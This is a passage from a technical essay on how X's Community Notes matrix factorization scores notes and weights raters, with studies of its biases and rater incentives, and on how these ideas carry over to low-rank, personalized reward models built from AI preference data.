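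In the published model, the penalties determine where zero is set on the rater factor scale, because moving it changes the size of the factors and intercepts but not the prediction errors. The sum of the squared rater factors is always smallest when zero is at the raters' mean. For the six raters here, it is 5.33 at the mean and 6 at the midpoint. The penalty on rater factors therefore pulls the score towards a plain average. The intercept penalty pulls zero towards the point where the notes' intercepts are smallest overall, which depends on which notes people have written. With only notes A and B, that point is also the raters' mean, since the global mean can absorb the 0.67 and leave both intercepts at 0.

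With real ratings, the two pulls can differ, and zero can end up somewhere else. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, reran X's open-source code on the public data and found that, before October 2022, about 58% of raters were on one side of zero and 42% on the other. If the two camps were equally far from zero, a note that pleased everyone on the larger side and nobody on the smaller would average 0.58 and have an intercept of 0.50, a smaller difference than in the example. A developer who wants the camps to count equally regardless of size should probably fix zero explicitly instead of leaving it to the penalties.

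The penalties also pull raters with few ratings towards zero, so a rater near zero may be a moderate or a partisan who has just joined. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings. Across all raters, the factors formed a single peak, because the penalties had drawn those with few ratings towards the center. Among raters with at least 50 ratings, two camps appeared.

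The model treats both as neutral, which can raise a note's score. Suppose the five raters who all called a note helpful are new, so the model places them at +0.3 instead of +1. The exact fit with the smallest regularization penalty then gives the note an intercept of 0.69 instead of 0.17. The support is just as one-sided as before, but the model attributes less of it to viewpoint.

### The 2022 evaluation

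After 45 weeks, Birdwatch had 15,368 notes and about 160,700 ratings from 7,544 raters. Half the notes had four ratings or fewer, and only about 0.14% of the possible rater-note pairs had a rating. Wojcik and colleagues kept only raters with at least ten ratings and notes with at least five. That left 7,088 notes, 3,261 raters and 124,241 ratings, which covered about 0.5% of the possible pairs. They then dropped raters with a poor record and fitted the model again.

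The researchers surveyed Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch to find out whether the selected notes helped them. A control group saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, and a treatment group saw it with a note. Both groups then said whether they agreed with a sentence summarising the tweet's main claim. A third group saw the tweet with the note and said how helpful the note was.

The December 2021 survey wave compared several ways of selecting notes. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the 84% supermajority rule reduced agreement by 22%, the same reduction as for all the notes in the survey taken together, so the rule did not select more persuasive notes.

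The 41% is probably too high. Wojcik and colleagues used this wave to choose their algorithm, and the best result in such a comparison tends to be partly luck. When they tested the chosen algorithm on new notes in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%. The April wave also included notes with intercepts as low as 0.3, below the threshold for public display, which may have weakened the result. It included no supermajority notes for comparison, so the evidence that factorization beats voting comes only from the first wave.

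Perceived helpfulness matters more for preference data because it is closer to what raters of AI responses report. The table shows the share of respondents who found the notes at least somewhat helpful.

| Respondents | Supermajority rule, December 2021 | Matrix factorization, December 2021 | Matrix factorization, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| Independents | 41% | 51% | 53% |
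| Republicans | 35% | 47% | 48% |

In the first wave, factorization did better with all three groups, and the gain was largest among Republicans, who made up about a fifth of the sample. A developer would hope that removing viewpoint improves scores among people with minority views. But the Republican score for factorization has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, as large as the gain.

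In April 2022, Democrats were also still 30 points more likely than Republicans to find the selected notes helpful. The model selects notes based on agreement among volunteer raters, and the Republicans among them may differ from Republicans in general.

The survey provides less evidence about accuracy. Before each wave, Wojcik and colleagues removed by hand a few notes that contained factual errors. In April 2022, three of the removed notes had scored well enough to qualify. In a later experiment on Twitter, people who could see notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts with notes attached. The experiment compared seeing notes with not seeing them, so it doesn't show which way of selecting notes is best.

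### One axis or several

Wojcik and colleagues gave each rater and each note a single viewpoint number. Adding a second number reduced the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073 and made the results harder to interpret and replicate. They expected to add more viewpoint dimensions as the number of contributors grew, but X's scorers still use one.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested that choice on 55.7 million ratings from July 2026. They hid 2% of the ratings, fitted the model with different numbers of axes, and measured its typical error in predicting the hidden ratings on the 0-to-1 scale.

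| Viewpoint axes | Typical error on hidden ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

The second axis reduces the error by 6% and the third by 0.3%. The 6% reduction is not much larger than the 4% that Wojcik and colleagues dismissed in 2022, but it is much harder to attribute to chance because it is based on many more ratings. It also recurred in each of five random splits of the data.

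Andreou and Sirivianos also shuffled the ratings at random to remove any real viewpoints, then fitted two axes to the shuffled data. Each axis accounted for about half of the variation in the note factors, but together they didn't improve the predictions at all. The test of whether an axis is real is therefore whether it improves predictions of hidden ratings, not how much variation it accounts for. The same test would suit a reward model with viewpoint factors.

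A second axis could still reflect topics instead of viewpoints. To rule this out, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then used those fixed positions to predict ratings on the two excluded topics. Adding the second axis reduced the prediction error from 0.335 to 0.271 on COVID notes and from 0.352 to 0.282 on Ukraine notes. People's ratings of notes on topics such as elections, guns or scams therefore help predict how they will rate notes on COVID and Ukraine, beyond what the first axis captures.

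The meaning of the second axis is less certain. The researchers interpret the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on the second, but they did not measure trust directly. Region and language explain about 7% of the variation in raters' positions on the second axis, and leniency may explain a little more. Any rotation of the two axes also gives identical predictions, so "left-right" and "trust" are convenient choices of direction that fit the data no better than other rotations would. Rotating the axes does not change the notes' intercepts, but moving the zero point does.

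Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters on the first axis. X had published 71.5% of those that also barely divided raters on the second axis, but 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second axis would change fewer publication decisions than this gap suggests. The divisive notes had low intercepts in the two-axis model too, so a rule based only on the intercept would still reject most of them. However, the one-axis model can't distinguish these notes, which people at one end of the second axis like, from notes that nobody likes very much.

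One axis is unlikely to cover every way people disagree about AI responses. If a reward model leaves out an axis and a response's raters mostly sit at one end of it, their shared taste can shift the response's intercept.

### Raters who choose what to rate

Most Community Notes ratings come from people who came across the post while using the app. Wojcik and colleagues found that people who follow an author are much more likely to rate notes on that author's posts. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of raters gave about 80% of the roughly 184 million ratings up to December 2025. The most active raters were more polarized than the rest, and they returned to the same authors more often than chance would explain.

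Factorization can correct for some of this. In the six-rater example, the absence of one rater from the smaller camp didn't change note A's intercept, because the other rater in that camp held the same opinion. But factorization can't correct for people who decide whether to rate a note based on what they think of it. Two of the four raters at +1 found note B unhelpful. If those two don't rate it, the data contain no record of their disagreement. The remaining four ratings are all helpful, and the intercept rises from 0.75 to 1.

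As a partial remedy, X sometimes shows people notes at random and marks the resulting ratings in the public data (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). Between November 2025 and August 2026, about 91% of these ratings on published notes were "helpful", excluding those in the middle category. This is reassuring, but the random ratings are few, and Laprevotte counted only notes that had at least three.

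Paid raters of AI responses usually judge the pairs a developer gives them, which avoids most of this problem. Chatbot users who vote on responses during normal use choose their own prompts and decide whether to vote, so their data are more like Community Notes data.

Relying on a few raters for much of the data is a problem even without any selection. Nudo and colleagues reran X's code with some of the most active raters removed and found that which notes were published often depended on a few dozen people. A preference dataset in which a few raters supply most of the labels could be just as sensitive, and a developer can check by refitting the reward model without those raters.

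### What X has added since 2022

X now refits the model every hour, on roughly 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to Laprevotte. A note still needs an intercept of at least 0.40, but it now also needs a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5 and a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. The limit on the factor excludes some notes that meet the intercept threshold. For example, the note supported by five newcomers at +0.3 had an intercept of 0.69 but a factor of about 1.03, so it would now fail.

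Community Notes also uses separate models for particular topics and groups of users. Since late 2025, another scorer has published notes with fewer ratings after an initial pass by the main model. *Gaming Consensus* mentions a search for groups of raters who act together, a model that predicts whether a note's status will flip, and waiting periods that give provisionally helpful notes time to gather more ratings. X has tightened its rules on whose ratings count, and since July 2025 it has accepted notes written by AI, which human raters judge like any others.

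The intercept penalty is still at the center of the system, and Laprevotte works out what it does to a note with few ratings. If $\bar{r}$ is the average of what is left of a note's ratings after subtracting the global mean, leniency and viewpoint, and $k$ is the number of ratings, then

$$i_n = \bar{r} \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97}.$$

Every note in effect starts with about nine unhelpful ratings from neutral raters. A note with 9 real ratings needs an $\bar{r}$ of 0.80 to reach an intercept of 0.40, while a note with 90 needs 0.44.

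A favorable rating can therefore lower a note's intercept. Suppose a note has 20 ratings and an $\bar{r}$ of 0.58, which puts its intercept just over 0.40. A lenient rater who shares the note's viewpoint then rates it helpful. The model already predicted 0.9 for this rater, so the new rating adds only 0.1 to the total while raising the count by one. If nothing else changes, the intercept falls to 0.39, below the threshold the note must meet.

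The penalty holds back many good notes, but on average they are worse than the ones it lets through. Laprevotte found that about a third of the unpublished notes that had passed every other test would be published if they kept receiving similar ratings. In a simplified copy of the system, cutting the penalty from 0.15 to 0.05 published about 37,000 more notes. People who saw these notes at random called them helpful 81% of the time, compared with 91% for the notes X had published.

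Laprevotte then tried a rule that uses the raters' viewpoints but ignores the notes' intercepts and factors. It adds up support and opposition separately for raters on each side of zero, and publishes a note if its evidence is at least as strong, on every count, as that of five notes X published earlier. This rule reproduced 75% of X's publications, so much of the factorization's value may lie in identifying which raters usually disagree. A developer with preference data could use it for that and then combine the votes in a simpler way.

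### Notes that lose their status

X keeps rescoring a published note as new ratings arrive, until the note's status locks two weeks after its creation. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on political posts, health posts and posts by influential accounts disappeared more often than others.

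Displaying a note changes who rates it and how. Ratings came in 39% faster in the four hours after display than before, and 90% faster for notes that later disappeared. Chuai and colleagues compared each rater's past ratings with those of the note's author to see whether their views were similar. After the note appeared, raters with similar views became more favorable, while those with opposing views, who supplied only about 8% of the ratings in this period, became more negative.

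Chuai and colleagues reran the scoring without the opponents' later ratings, and the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most. They conclude that polarized rating, more than poor quality, makes notes disappear. The rerun is weak evidence for this, because removing mostly negative ratings will raise almost any note's score. Bridging is also supposed to give weight to people who disagree with a note's author. If those people see the note and reject it in good faith, the algorithm is working as designed when it withdraws the note. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish partisan disagreement from coordinated manipulation with their data.

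Some of these notes would probably have lost their published status even if displaying them had not changed anyone's behavior. X publishes a note when its uncertain score crosses 0.40, and some scores cross by chance and fall back as more ratings arrive. Similarly, if a developer picks the responses with the highest estimated quality and each estimate rests on a handful of ratings, many of those responses will have scored high by chance. Removing the effect of raters' viewpoints doesn't prevent this.

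## Deciding which Community Notes raters to trust

After the model subtracts leniency and viewpoint, it weights every rater equally when scoring a note. Some raters read the note and check its source, while others vote at a glance. If the system could tell them apart, it could rely on the careful ones and publish good notes sooner. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it has to estimate raters' reliability from the ratings alone.

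Community Notes scores raters by how often they agree with a note's final outcome. Two research groups have proposed replacements. One would give more weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts well, and the other to raters whose ratings rise and fall with the quality of the note. The two proposals can rank the same raters in opposite orders.

### Agreement with the outcome

Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of the system's documentation, gives each rater the score

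$$\frac{s - 10h}{t}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of valid ratings the person has made, $s$ is how many of them matched the note's final status, and $h$ is how many times the person rated a note helpful when raters broadly marked it as harassing or abusive. A person's ratings count in the second round of scoring only if their score is at least 0.66. Someone with 35 matches in 50 valid ratings scores 0.70 and passes. Rating one such abusive note helpful would lower that score to 0.50.

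A rating is valid only if the rater made it before the note received its status, so raters can't improve their score by copying a known result. The note must also end up rated "helpful" or "not helpful". *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87.7% of notes from the first four years had neither status, so the system judges raters on about one note in eight. Two-thirds of the notes that did receive one of these statuses were "helpful", which requires support from people with different viewpoints. The score therefore leaves out most of the notes on which people with different viewpoints disagree.

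In September 2022, Twitter also began using agreement to decide which new contributors could write notes. They would start with a "Rating Impact" of zero and have to reach five before writing any. Rating Impact goes up when a contributor's rating matches the note's eventual status and down when it doesn't.

People who want to write notes now have a reason to guess the outcome instead of giving their own opinion. Alimohammadi and colleagues model this as a compromise. If a rater privately values a note at $r$ and expects the system to settle on $m$, the rater reports

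$$a = w\,r + (1-w)\,m,$$

where $w$ is smaller for more controversial notes. A rater who thinks a note deserves 0.2, expects an outcome of 0.8 and weights the two equally will report 0.5, or "somewhat helpful". The factorization then treats this 0.5 as an opinion. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that it recovers the true helpfulness of notes when everyone reports honestly (given enough ratings and some assumptions about who rates what), and that it gets at least some notes wrong when people compromise like this. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove the error, because the new ratings contain the same guesses.

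### Did raters start to conform?

To see whether this happened, Alimohammadi and colleagues refitted the factorization every week from June 2022 to May 2023 and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side of the viewpoint axis | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating, 1,202 continuing users | 0.792 | 0.525 |
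| Squared error in fitting the current week's ratings | 0.049 | 0.106 |
| Squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

The viewpoint match is the rater's factor multiplied by the note's factor. A weaker correlation means ratings depended less on whether a note suited the rater's side. Raters on the minority side also moved towards topics where agreement is easier. Over the 12 weeks after the change, the share of their ratings on controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters, although they didn't rate less overall.

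Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, meaning that minority raters started voting for the outcome they expected. The ratings are consistent with this explanation, but the timing of the rule makes it doubtful. The Community Notes account announced on 21 December 2022, in a post quoted by BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022), that the September requirement had covered only new contributors and would now cover everyone. The comparison of the 1,202 continuing users ended on 1 January, so those who had joined before September, probably most of them, were free of the requirement for 81 of the 92 days in the "after" period. Even when the rule was extended in December, anyone who had already earned enough impact could still write notes.

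Older contributors may still have cared about their scores, or guessed that the requirement would eventually apply to them. However, agreement with the outcome already mattered before September, because Wojcik and colleagues were dropping raters with a poor record before the final fit.

It is better to look for an effect among newcomers, since the requirement applied to them from the start. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared them with contributors who were active before October, and found that the earlier group's factors moved about 0.05 towards the majority by January while the newcomers' hardly moved. They take this as evidence that people who lived through the change adapted to it, but the group that moved was mostly exempt from the requirement. Newcomers may have conformed from their first rating, which would leave no shift to observe, but then we can't learn much from the comparison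 either way.

The size of the early group's shift also depends on which code is used. The share of early users on the minority side fell by 6.6 percentage points between the two periods with X's December 2022 code, and by 3.0 points with part of the May 2025 code, which keeps the axis more stable over time.

Several other things changed in the same months. Gizmodo's *Twitter Is Expanding Its Birdwatch Community Debunking System* reported that Twitter would start admitting 1,000 contributors a week. Notes became visible to all US users around 6 October, according to Nieman Lab (2022), and later that year Twitter changed the algorithm to identify more low-quality notes, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Praises Improved ‘Community Notes’*. Following the same 1,202 people rules out a change in who was rating, but not a change in what they rated. If they saw fewer notes about elections and more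 about scams, viewpoint would explain less of their ratings even if nobody had changed their mind about any note.

The rise in prediction error fits conformity least well. If raters all lean towards the same expected outcome, the note's intercept can absorb the shift, and their ratings should become easier to predict. In Alimohammadi and colleagues' formula, the error could double only if people's guesses about the outcome varied much more than the random part of their opinions. A simpler explanation is that much of the pool was now new raters whose viewpoints the model couldn't yet estimate.

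The evidence on controversial topics is also mixed. When Alimohammadi and colleagues sorted posts by topic, the share whose first note became "helpful" rose from 6.1% to 12.6% for controversial topics and from 6.2% to 19.9% for the rest. They mention that Twitter relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time. When they instead classified notes with an extreme viewpoint factor as controversial, the controversial share fell from 14.3% to 8.0%.

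The ratings became less divided by viewpoint, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the rule caused the change. A better test would compare each newcomer's ratings just before and just after they reach a score of five, because the pressure to agree should ease once they can write notes. The theoretical result doesn't depend on what happened in 2022. If people's ratings partly reflect what they expect others to say, factorization can't remove that distortion.

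### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a rule under which agreement with the outcome earns nothing. They fit the ordinary model and calculate each rater's residuals, the differences between the ratings the person gave and the ratings the model predicted. Then they fit the model again, multiplying each squared error by

$$\frac{1}{\hat\sigma_u^2},$$

where $\hat\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of rater $u$'s residuals. A rater with a variance of 0.05 gets a weight of 20, and one with a variance of 0.20 gets a weight of 5.

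This is a standard statistical method for combining measurements from instruments of unequal precision. It also preserves the influence of raters who reliably oppose the majority along the viewpoint axis. Their residuals are small because the viewpoint factor accounts for their opposition, whereas a rule based on raw agreement would reduce their influence. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that if all raters report honestly and their remaining errors are random, no other fixed set of positive weights gives more precise note scores in a large enough dataset.

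They tested the rule on ratings from mid-2023 to mid-2024 by predicting each week's ratings from the weeks before. Inverse-variance weighting lowered the average error by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. The gap suggests that most of the gain came on ratings the model already predicted fairly well, and that large errors shrank much less.

The gain may not come entirely from the weights. The weighted fit keeps the original penalties on large values but doesn't rescale the weights to average one. With a typical residual variance of about 0.1, the average weight is around 10, and multiplying all the errors by 10 has the same effect as dividing every penalty by 10. The test therefore changed both how much each rater counts and how strongly the model pulls its estimates towards zero. An ordinary fit with penalties a tenth as large would separate the two effects. The distinction matters because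 Laprevotte found that weakening the intercept penalty gets many more notes published without changing any rater's weight.

### Weighting raters by their sensitivity to quality

Goyal and colleagues considered and rejected inverse-variance weights. They calculated these weights for raters in 2024 and found that they rose sharply with ideological extremity. The weights favor partisans, whose ratings are predictable. They also favor anyone who calls every note helpful, because the leniency term accounts for those ratings. A thoughtful rater whose politics don't fit on one axis is harder to predict and gets less weight.

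Their alternative, Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization, adds one number for each rater to the Community Notes model:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u\, i_n + f_u f_n .$$

The new number $\rho_u$ is the rater's sensitivity to quality. It is never negative, and setting it to 1 for every rater gives the ordinary model. If it is 0, the rater's votes depend only on leniency, viewpoint and chance.

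To estimate it, take what is left of each rating after subtracting everything except quality, $d_{un} = r_{un} - \mu - i_u - f_u f_n$. The sensitivity is the slope that best relates these remainders to the intercepts of the notes the person rated:

$$\rho_u = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_n i_n d_{un} + \lambda}{\sum_n i_n^2 + \lambda}\right).$$

The constant $\lambda$ pulls the estimate towards 1, so a new rater starts with ordinary influence and loses it only as evidence builds up. Goyal and colleagues point out that a designer could pull towards 0 instead, which would make raters earn their influence but would slow the scoring of new notes.

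The notes' intercepts then become weighted averages of the remainders. With the viewpoint terms held fixed,

$$i_n = \frac{\sum_u \rho_u d_{un}}{\sum_u \rho_u^2 + \lambda_n},$$

where $\lambda_n$ is the penalty on note intercepts. The computer alternates between fitting the rest of the model and updating the sensitivities, for five rounds.

Two invented raters show how this differs from inverse-variance weighting. Hal votes exactly as his viewpoint predicts, so nothing is left of his ratings after that prediction is subtracted. Ida responds to quality, but inconsistently.

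| | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Note 4 | Residual variance | Inverse-variance weight | Sensitivity with $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note's intercept | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | | | |
| Hal's remainder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 25 | 0 |
| Ida's remainder | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.5 | 0.09 | 11 | 1 |

Hal's ratings contain no information about quality, but his residuals are still small because notes differ by only 0.2 in either direction. Inverse-variance weighting therefore gives him more than twice Ida's weight.

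In practice, four notes are too few to distinguish Hal from Ida. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, $\lambda$ works out to about 2.2, which would leave Hal's sensitivity at 0.93. After 400 notes with the same pattern, it would be 0.12, while Ida's would still be 1. Suppose a new note then leaves a remainder of 0 for Hal and 0.5 for Ida. If we ignore the penalty on the note, its intercept is 0.25 with equal weights, 0.15 with inverse-variance weights, and 0.49 with sensitivity weights.

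Real raters are less extreme than Hal. Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to 45 million ratings of political notes from the six months before the 2024 US election. The median rater had a sensitivity of 1.01, the bottom tenth were below 0.79, and the bottom hundredth were below 0.48. Sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with ideological extremity (−0.075).

A rater's slope also seems to be a lasting trait. Goyal and colleagues randomly split each person's ratings in half and estimated the slope in each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings, but only at 0.33 among those with 20 to 50.

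Their main test measured how quickly each model settles on a score. They trained both models on ratings up to a given date, held the raters' numbers fixed, and scored new notes from small random samples of their ratings. They compared these early scores with those from a later fit. The new model needed 27% fewer ratings to match the ordinary model's accuracy at 20 ratings, 26% fewer at 40, 30% fewer at 80 and 40% fewer at 160.

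Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy only by comparing each model's estimates with its own later ones. A rule that scored notes by their length would match its own later scores without any ratings. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say the test would not detect a model that converges quickly on the wrong answer. The test also covered only notes that eventually got at least 200 ratings, and most notes get far fewer.

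They therefore ran a second test on simulated ratings, where they knew each note's true quality. Some of the simulated raters ignored quality and voted by ideology, at random, or the same way every time. When 30% of raters did this, the new model's squared error was 0.143, compared with 0.194 for the ordinary model. At 50%, the errors were 0.204 and 0.324. The new model did slightly better even when no raters ignored quality (0.101 compared with 0.107).

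This is better evidence, but the simulation favors the method because all the good raters respond to the same quality with the same strength, and the bad ones don't respond to it at all. Raykar and colleagues' simulation of radiologists favored their method in a similar way. Coordinated raters can also shift notes' scores, and Goyal and colleagues found that sensitivity weights reduce the shift.

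### Why better prediction can come with worse scores

One study finds that inverse-variance weights improve predictions, and the other finds that they favor partisans. The second finding may partly explain the first. Nudo and colleagues found that the most active raters are more polarized than the rest, so the people whose ratings are easiest to predict also supply many of the ratings in the test. A model that describes those people more closely will score well on next week's ratings, even if its estimates of quality get worse.

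Suppose 80 of the next 100 ratings come from partisans and the other 20 come from raters who pay attention to quality. One model misses the partisans' ratings by 0.1 on average and the other raters' by 0.4, for an overall error of 0.16. A second model misses them by 0.2 and 0.3, for an overall error of 0.22. The first model predicts better overall, but the second describes the raters who pay attention to quality more accurately.

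Another reason applies no matter who supplies the ratings. Moving the zero point of the viewpoint axis changes the notes' intercepts but not the predictions, so we can't determine which set of intercepts is right by testing predictions. Weights that favor one group of raters can move the zero point, because they change how the penalties balance against the errors.

Predicting hidden ratings is still a useful check, because a model that does it badly has probably estimated people's viewpoints badly, and its scores will be less accurate as a result. Goyal and colleagues' model also lowers the squared error on hidden ratings, by 2.6%, which they treat as reassurance rather than the goal. But to choose between the two weighting rules, we'd need notes whose quality we know from some other source, and neither study compares the rules on such notes.

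Sensitivity in Goyal and colleagues' method is also a kind of agreement, because it measures how closely a person follows the consensus that remains after the model removes viewpoint. If the model removes only part of the viewpoint, people who differ from the majority in some other way will look insensitive to quality. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second axis in the Community Notes data. Goyal and colleagues repeated their tests with two axes and still saved 24% to 27% of ratings, so the gain doesn't depend on using one axis, but this result doesn't identify which raters lost influence in the one-axis version.

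They answer the worry about conformity by saying that an expert who spots a flaw others miss will regain influence once later raters agree with the expert. That could happen when the flaw is a factual error in a note.

### Paying and filtering preference raters

No later evidence will persuade the other raters that Chloe, who likes short answers, was right about length. A model of preference data can account for her choices if it has a viewpoint axis for length. If its only axis is about something else, such as when an AI should refuse a request, her taste stays in the remainder and lowers her sensitivity.

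Filtering by raw agreement would be worse for Chloe. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a clearly better response and half differ only in length. Chloe matches the majority on 95% of the clear pairs and 20% of the others, or 57.5% overall. A less careful rater who shares the majority's taste matches on 75% and 80%, or 77.5% overall. A cutoff of 66%, like the one in Community Notes, would remove Chloe and keep the less careful rater.

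Community Notes partly avoids this mistake by ignoring notes that never receive a verdict. A developer who uses the same cutoff but scores raters against the majority vote on every pair loses that protection. It would be fairer to score raters only on pairs where people from different parts of the viewpoint axis mostly agree, or on golden questions like those of Liu, Cai and colleagues. On the clear pairs alone, Chloe scores 95% and the careless rater scores 75%.

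The sensitivity model also carries over to comparisons between two responses. Leniency cancels out, and the chance that rater $u$ prefers response A to response B would be

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\rho_u (i_A - i_B) + f_u (f_A - f_B)\big).$$

This is the version of the Bradley-Terry model with a number for each rater's commitment, plus a term for viewpoint. It needs a lot of data from each rater. MultiPref has about 175 judgments per rater. For Community Notes raters with 100 to 200 ratings, the slopes estimated from each half of a person's ratings had a correlation of 0.64. MultiPref would therefore probably have enough data to find the worst raters, but not to rank the rest with much confidence. Many chatbot users vote only a few times, so their estimates would stay close to 1.

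Paying raters for agreement is riskier than filtering them. A developer who filters can keep the rejected judgments and restore them if the filter turns out to have removed a viewpoint rather than carelessness. A bonus for matching the majority gives raters a reason to report what they think others will choose, and when they do, the dataset has no record of their own preferences. Paying for careful work on golden questions avoids most of this problem.

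## Low-rank reward models: the factorization applied to AI responses

Community Notes raters score one note at a time, while most raters of AI responses choose between two. The factorization needs a small change to handle such choices. Since 2025, several research groups have built reward models this way to predict what each user likes. Getting a score that people with different viewpoints share takes an extra step.

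### From ratings to comparisons

In the Community Notes model, the global mean and a rater's leniency would add the same amount to the scores of both responses, so they cancel when the rater compares the two. Only quality and viewpoint are left. If $i$ is a response's quality and $f$ is a viewpoint factor, the Bradley-Terry model gives rater $u$'s chance of preferring response A to response B as

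$$P_u(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((i_A - i_B) + f_u (f_A - f_B)\big).$$

This is the comparison form of Goyal and colleagues' model with every rater's sensitivity set to 1. Each pair then has two unknowns, a quality gap and a viewpoint gap, and each rater has one unknown.

Suppose response A scores 0.5 lower than response B on quality but 1 higher on the viewpoint axis. For example, A might be a long answer with a small mistake, and most raters might like long answers. Suppose also that 80% of the raters are at +1 on the viewpoint axis and 20% are at −1.

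| Raters | Share of raters | Gap between A and B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| At +1 | 80% | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | 62.2% |
| At −1 | 20% | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 | 18.2% |
| All | 100% | | 53.4% |

A pooled model fits only the overall 53.4% preference for A. Its best-fitting gap is about 0.14 in A's favor, so training on its scores would push a language model towards A, even though the quality term favors B by 0.5. If the larger camp made up less than about 72% of the raters, most picks would go to B and the pooled model would favor B too. The pooled score and the quality term favor different responses only when one viewpoint is common enough to outweigh the difference in quality. As with notes, the quality gap depends on where zero lies on the viewpoint axis. Putting zero at the raters' mean would change the gap from 0.5 in B's favor to 0.1 in A's favor.

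### Most pairs have few raters

To measure both gaps for a single pair, a developer needs several people with different viewpoints to judge it. Wojcik and colleagues could require at least five ratings per note. MultiPref has four raters per pair, which is unusually many. According to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), most available datasets don't have several users' judgments of the same pair.

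In PRISM, for example, participants write their own prompts and use a slider to rate up to four answers, each from a model picked at random out of 21, according to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026). Nobody else judges those answers. Raj trained a reward model on a part of PRISM with 26,876 pairs from 1,391 participants, or about 19 pairs each. A table with a row for every participant and a column for every pair would have one entry in each column and be 0.07% full.

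One entry isn't enough to separate quality from viewpoint. If the only rater of a pair is at +1 and picks A, A may be the better response or may just suit people at +1. Any mixture of the two explains the pick equally well.

The table has another problem, which adding raters wouldn't solve. A reward model has to score responses that the language model hasn't written yet, so the table can't have columns for them. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of possible columns is astronomical. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 32,000 or more, and a text can be thousands of tokens long.

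The way around both problems is to predict a response's numbers from its text. A neural network reads prompt $x$ and response $y$ and returns a quality score and a viewpoint score, and the rater's own factor stays a learned number:

$$r_u(x,y) = q(x,y) + f_u\, f(x,y).$$

Raters no longer need to judge the same pairs, because the same features appear in many responses. If Ana keeps choosing the longer answer to her prompts and Chloe the shorter answer to hers, the model can place them at opposite ends of a length axis even though they have never judged the same response.

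Relying on this is risky when people write their own prompts. Suppose only raters at +1 ask about gun control. For those answers, we can't use the data to separate what is good from what those raters like, and the network may put either into $q$. The text-based model depends on the assumption that viewpoint affects ratings the same way on gun control as on subjects where both camps asked questions.

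Three research groups published closely related versions of this idea in 2025. They have no separate quality term. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions,

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{uK}\,\phi_K(x,y),$$

and only the weights differ between raters. The models are "low-rank" because $K$ is small compared with the number of raters. Quality could be one of the functions, with the same weight for everyone, but nothing in the formula requires it.

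### Starting from the table of picks

Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF. They found that fitting the weights and the reward functions together is unstable, because the two are multiplied together and the result depends heavily on the starting guess. PReF gets a better starting guess from the table of raters and pairs, which has a 1 where the rater chose the first response and a 0 where they chose the second.

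Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard operation on tables, gives each rater and each pair a short list of numbers, chosen so that their products come as close as possible to the entries. PReF trains a neural network to predict the pairs' numbers from the text. It then adjusts the network and the raters' weights together to make the observed picks as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. In tests, leaving out either the SVD or the penalty made the results vary more between training runs.

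The components that SVD finds need not correspond to quality and viewpoint. Suppose four raters judge two pairs, and we write +1 when a rater picks the first response and −1 when they pick the second. All four prefer a clear answer to a muddled one. Three prefer a long answer to a short one, and Chloe prefers the short one. The strongest component gives both pairs a score of 1, and only the three raters who like length have weight on it. The other component gives the pairs scores of 1 and −1, and only Chloe has weight on it. Each component therefore represents the taste of one camp, including the preference for clarity that both camps share. With Shenfeld and colleagues' 1s and 0s, the numbers are less tidy, but the strongest component still mixes clarity with length.

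PReF needs response pairs that several people have judged, so Shenfeld and colleagues mostly used simulated raters. Their Attributes dataset has 84 users played by GPT-4o. Each has two traits from a list of seven pairs of opposites, such as verbose or concise and formal or informal, and all 84 judge the same 100 response pairs. Twelve users want long answers, twelve want short ones, and the other 60 have no instruction about length. This even split favors personalisation because opposing tastes largely cancel in a pooled model.

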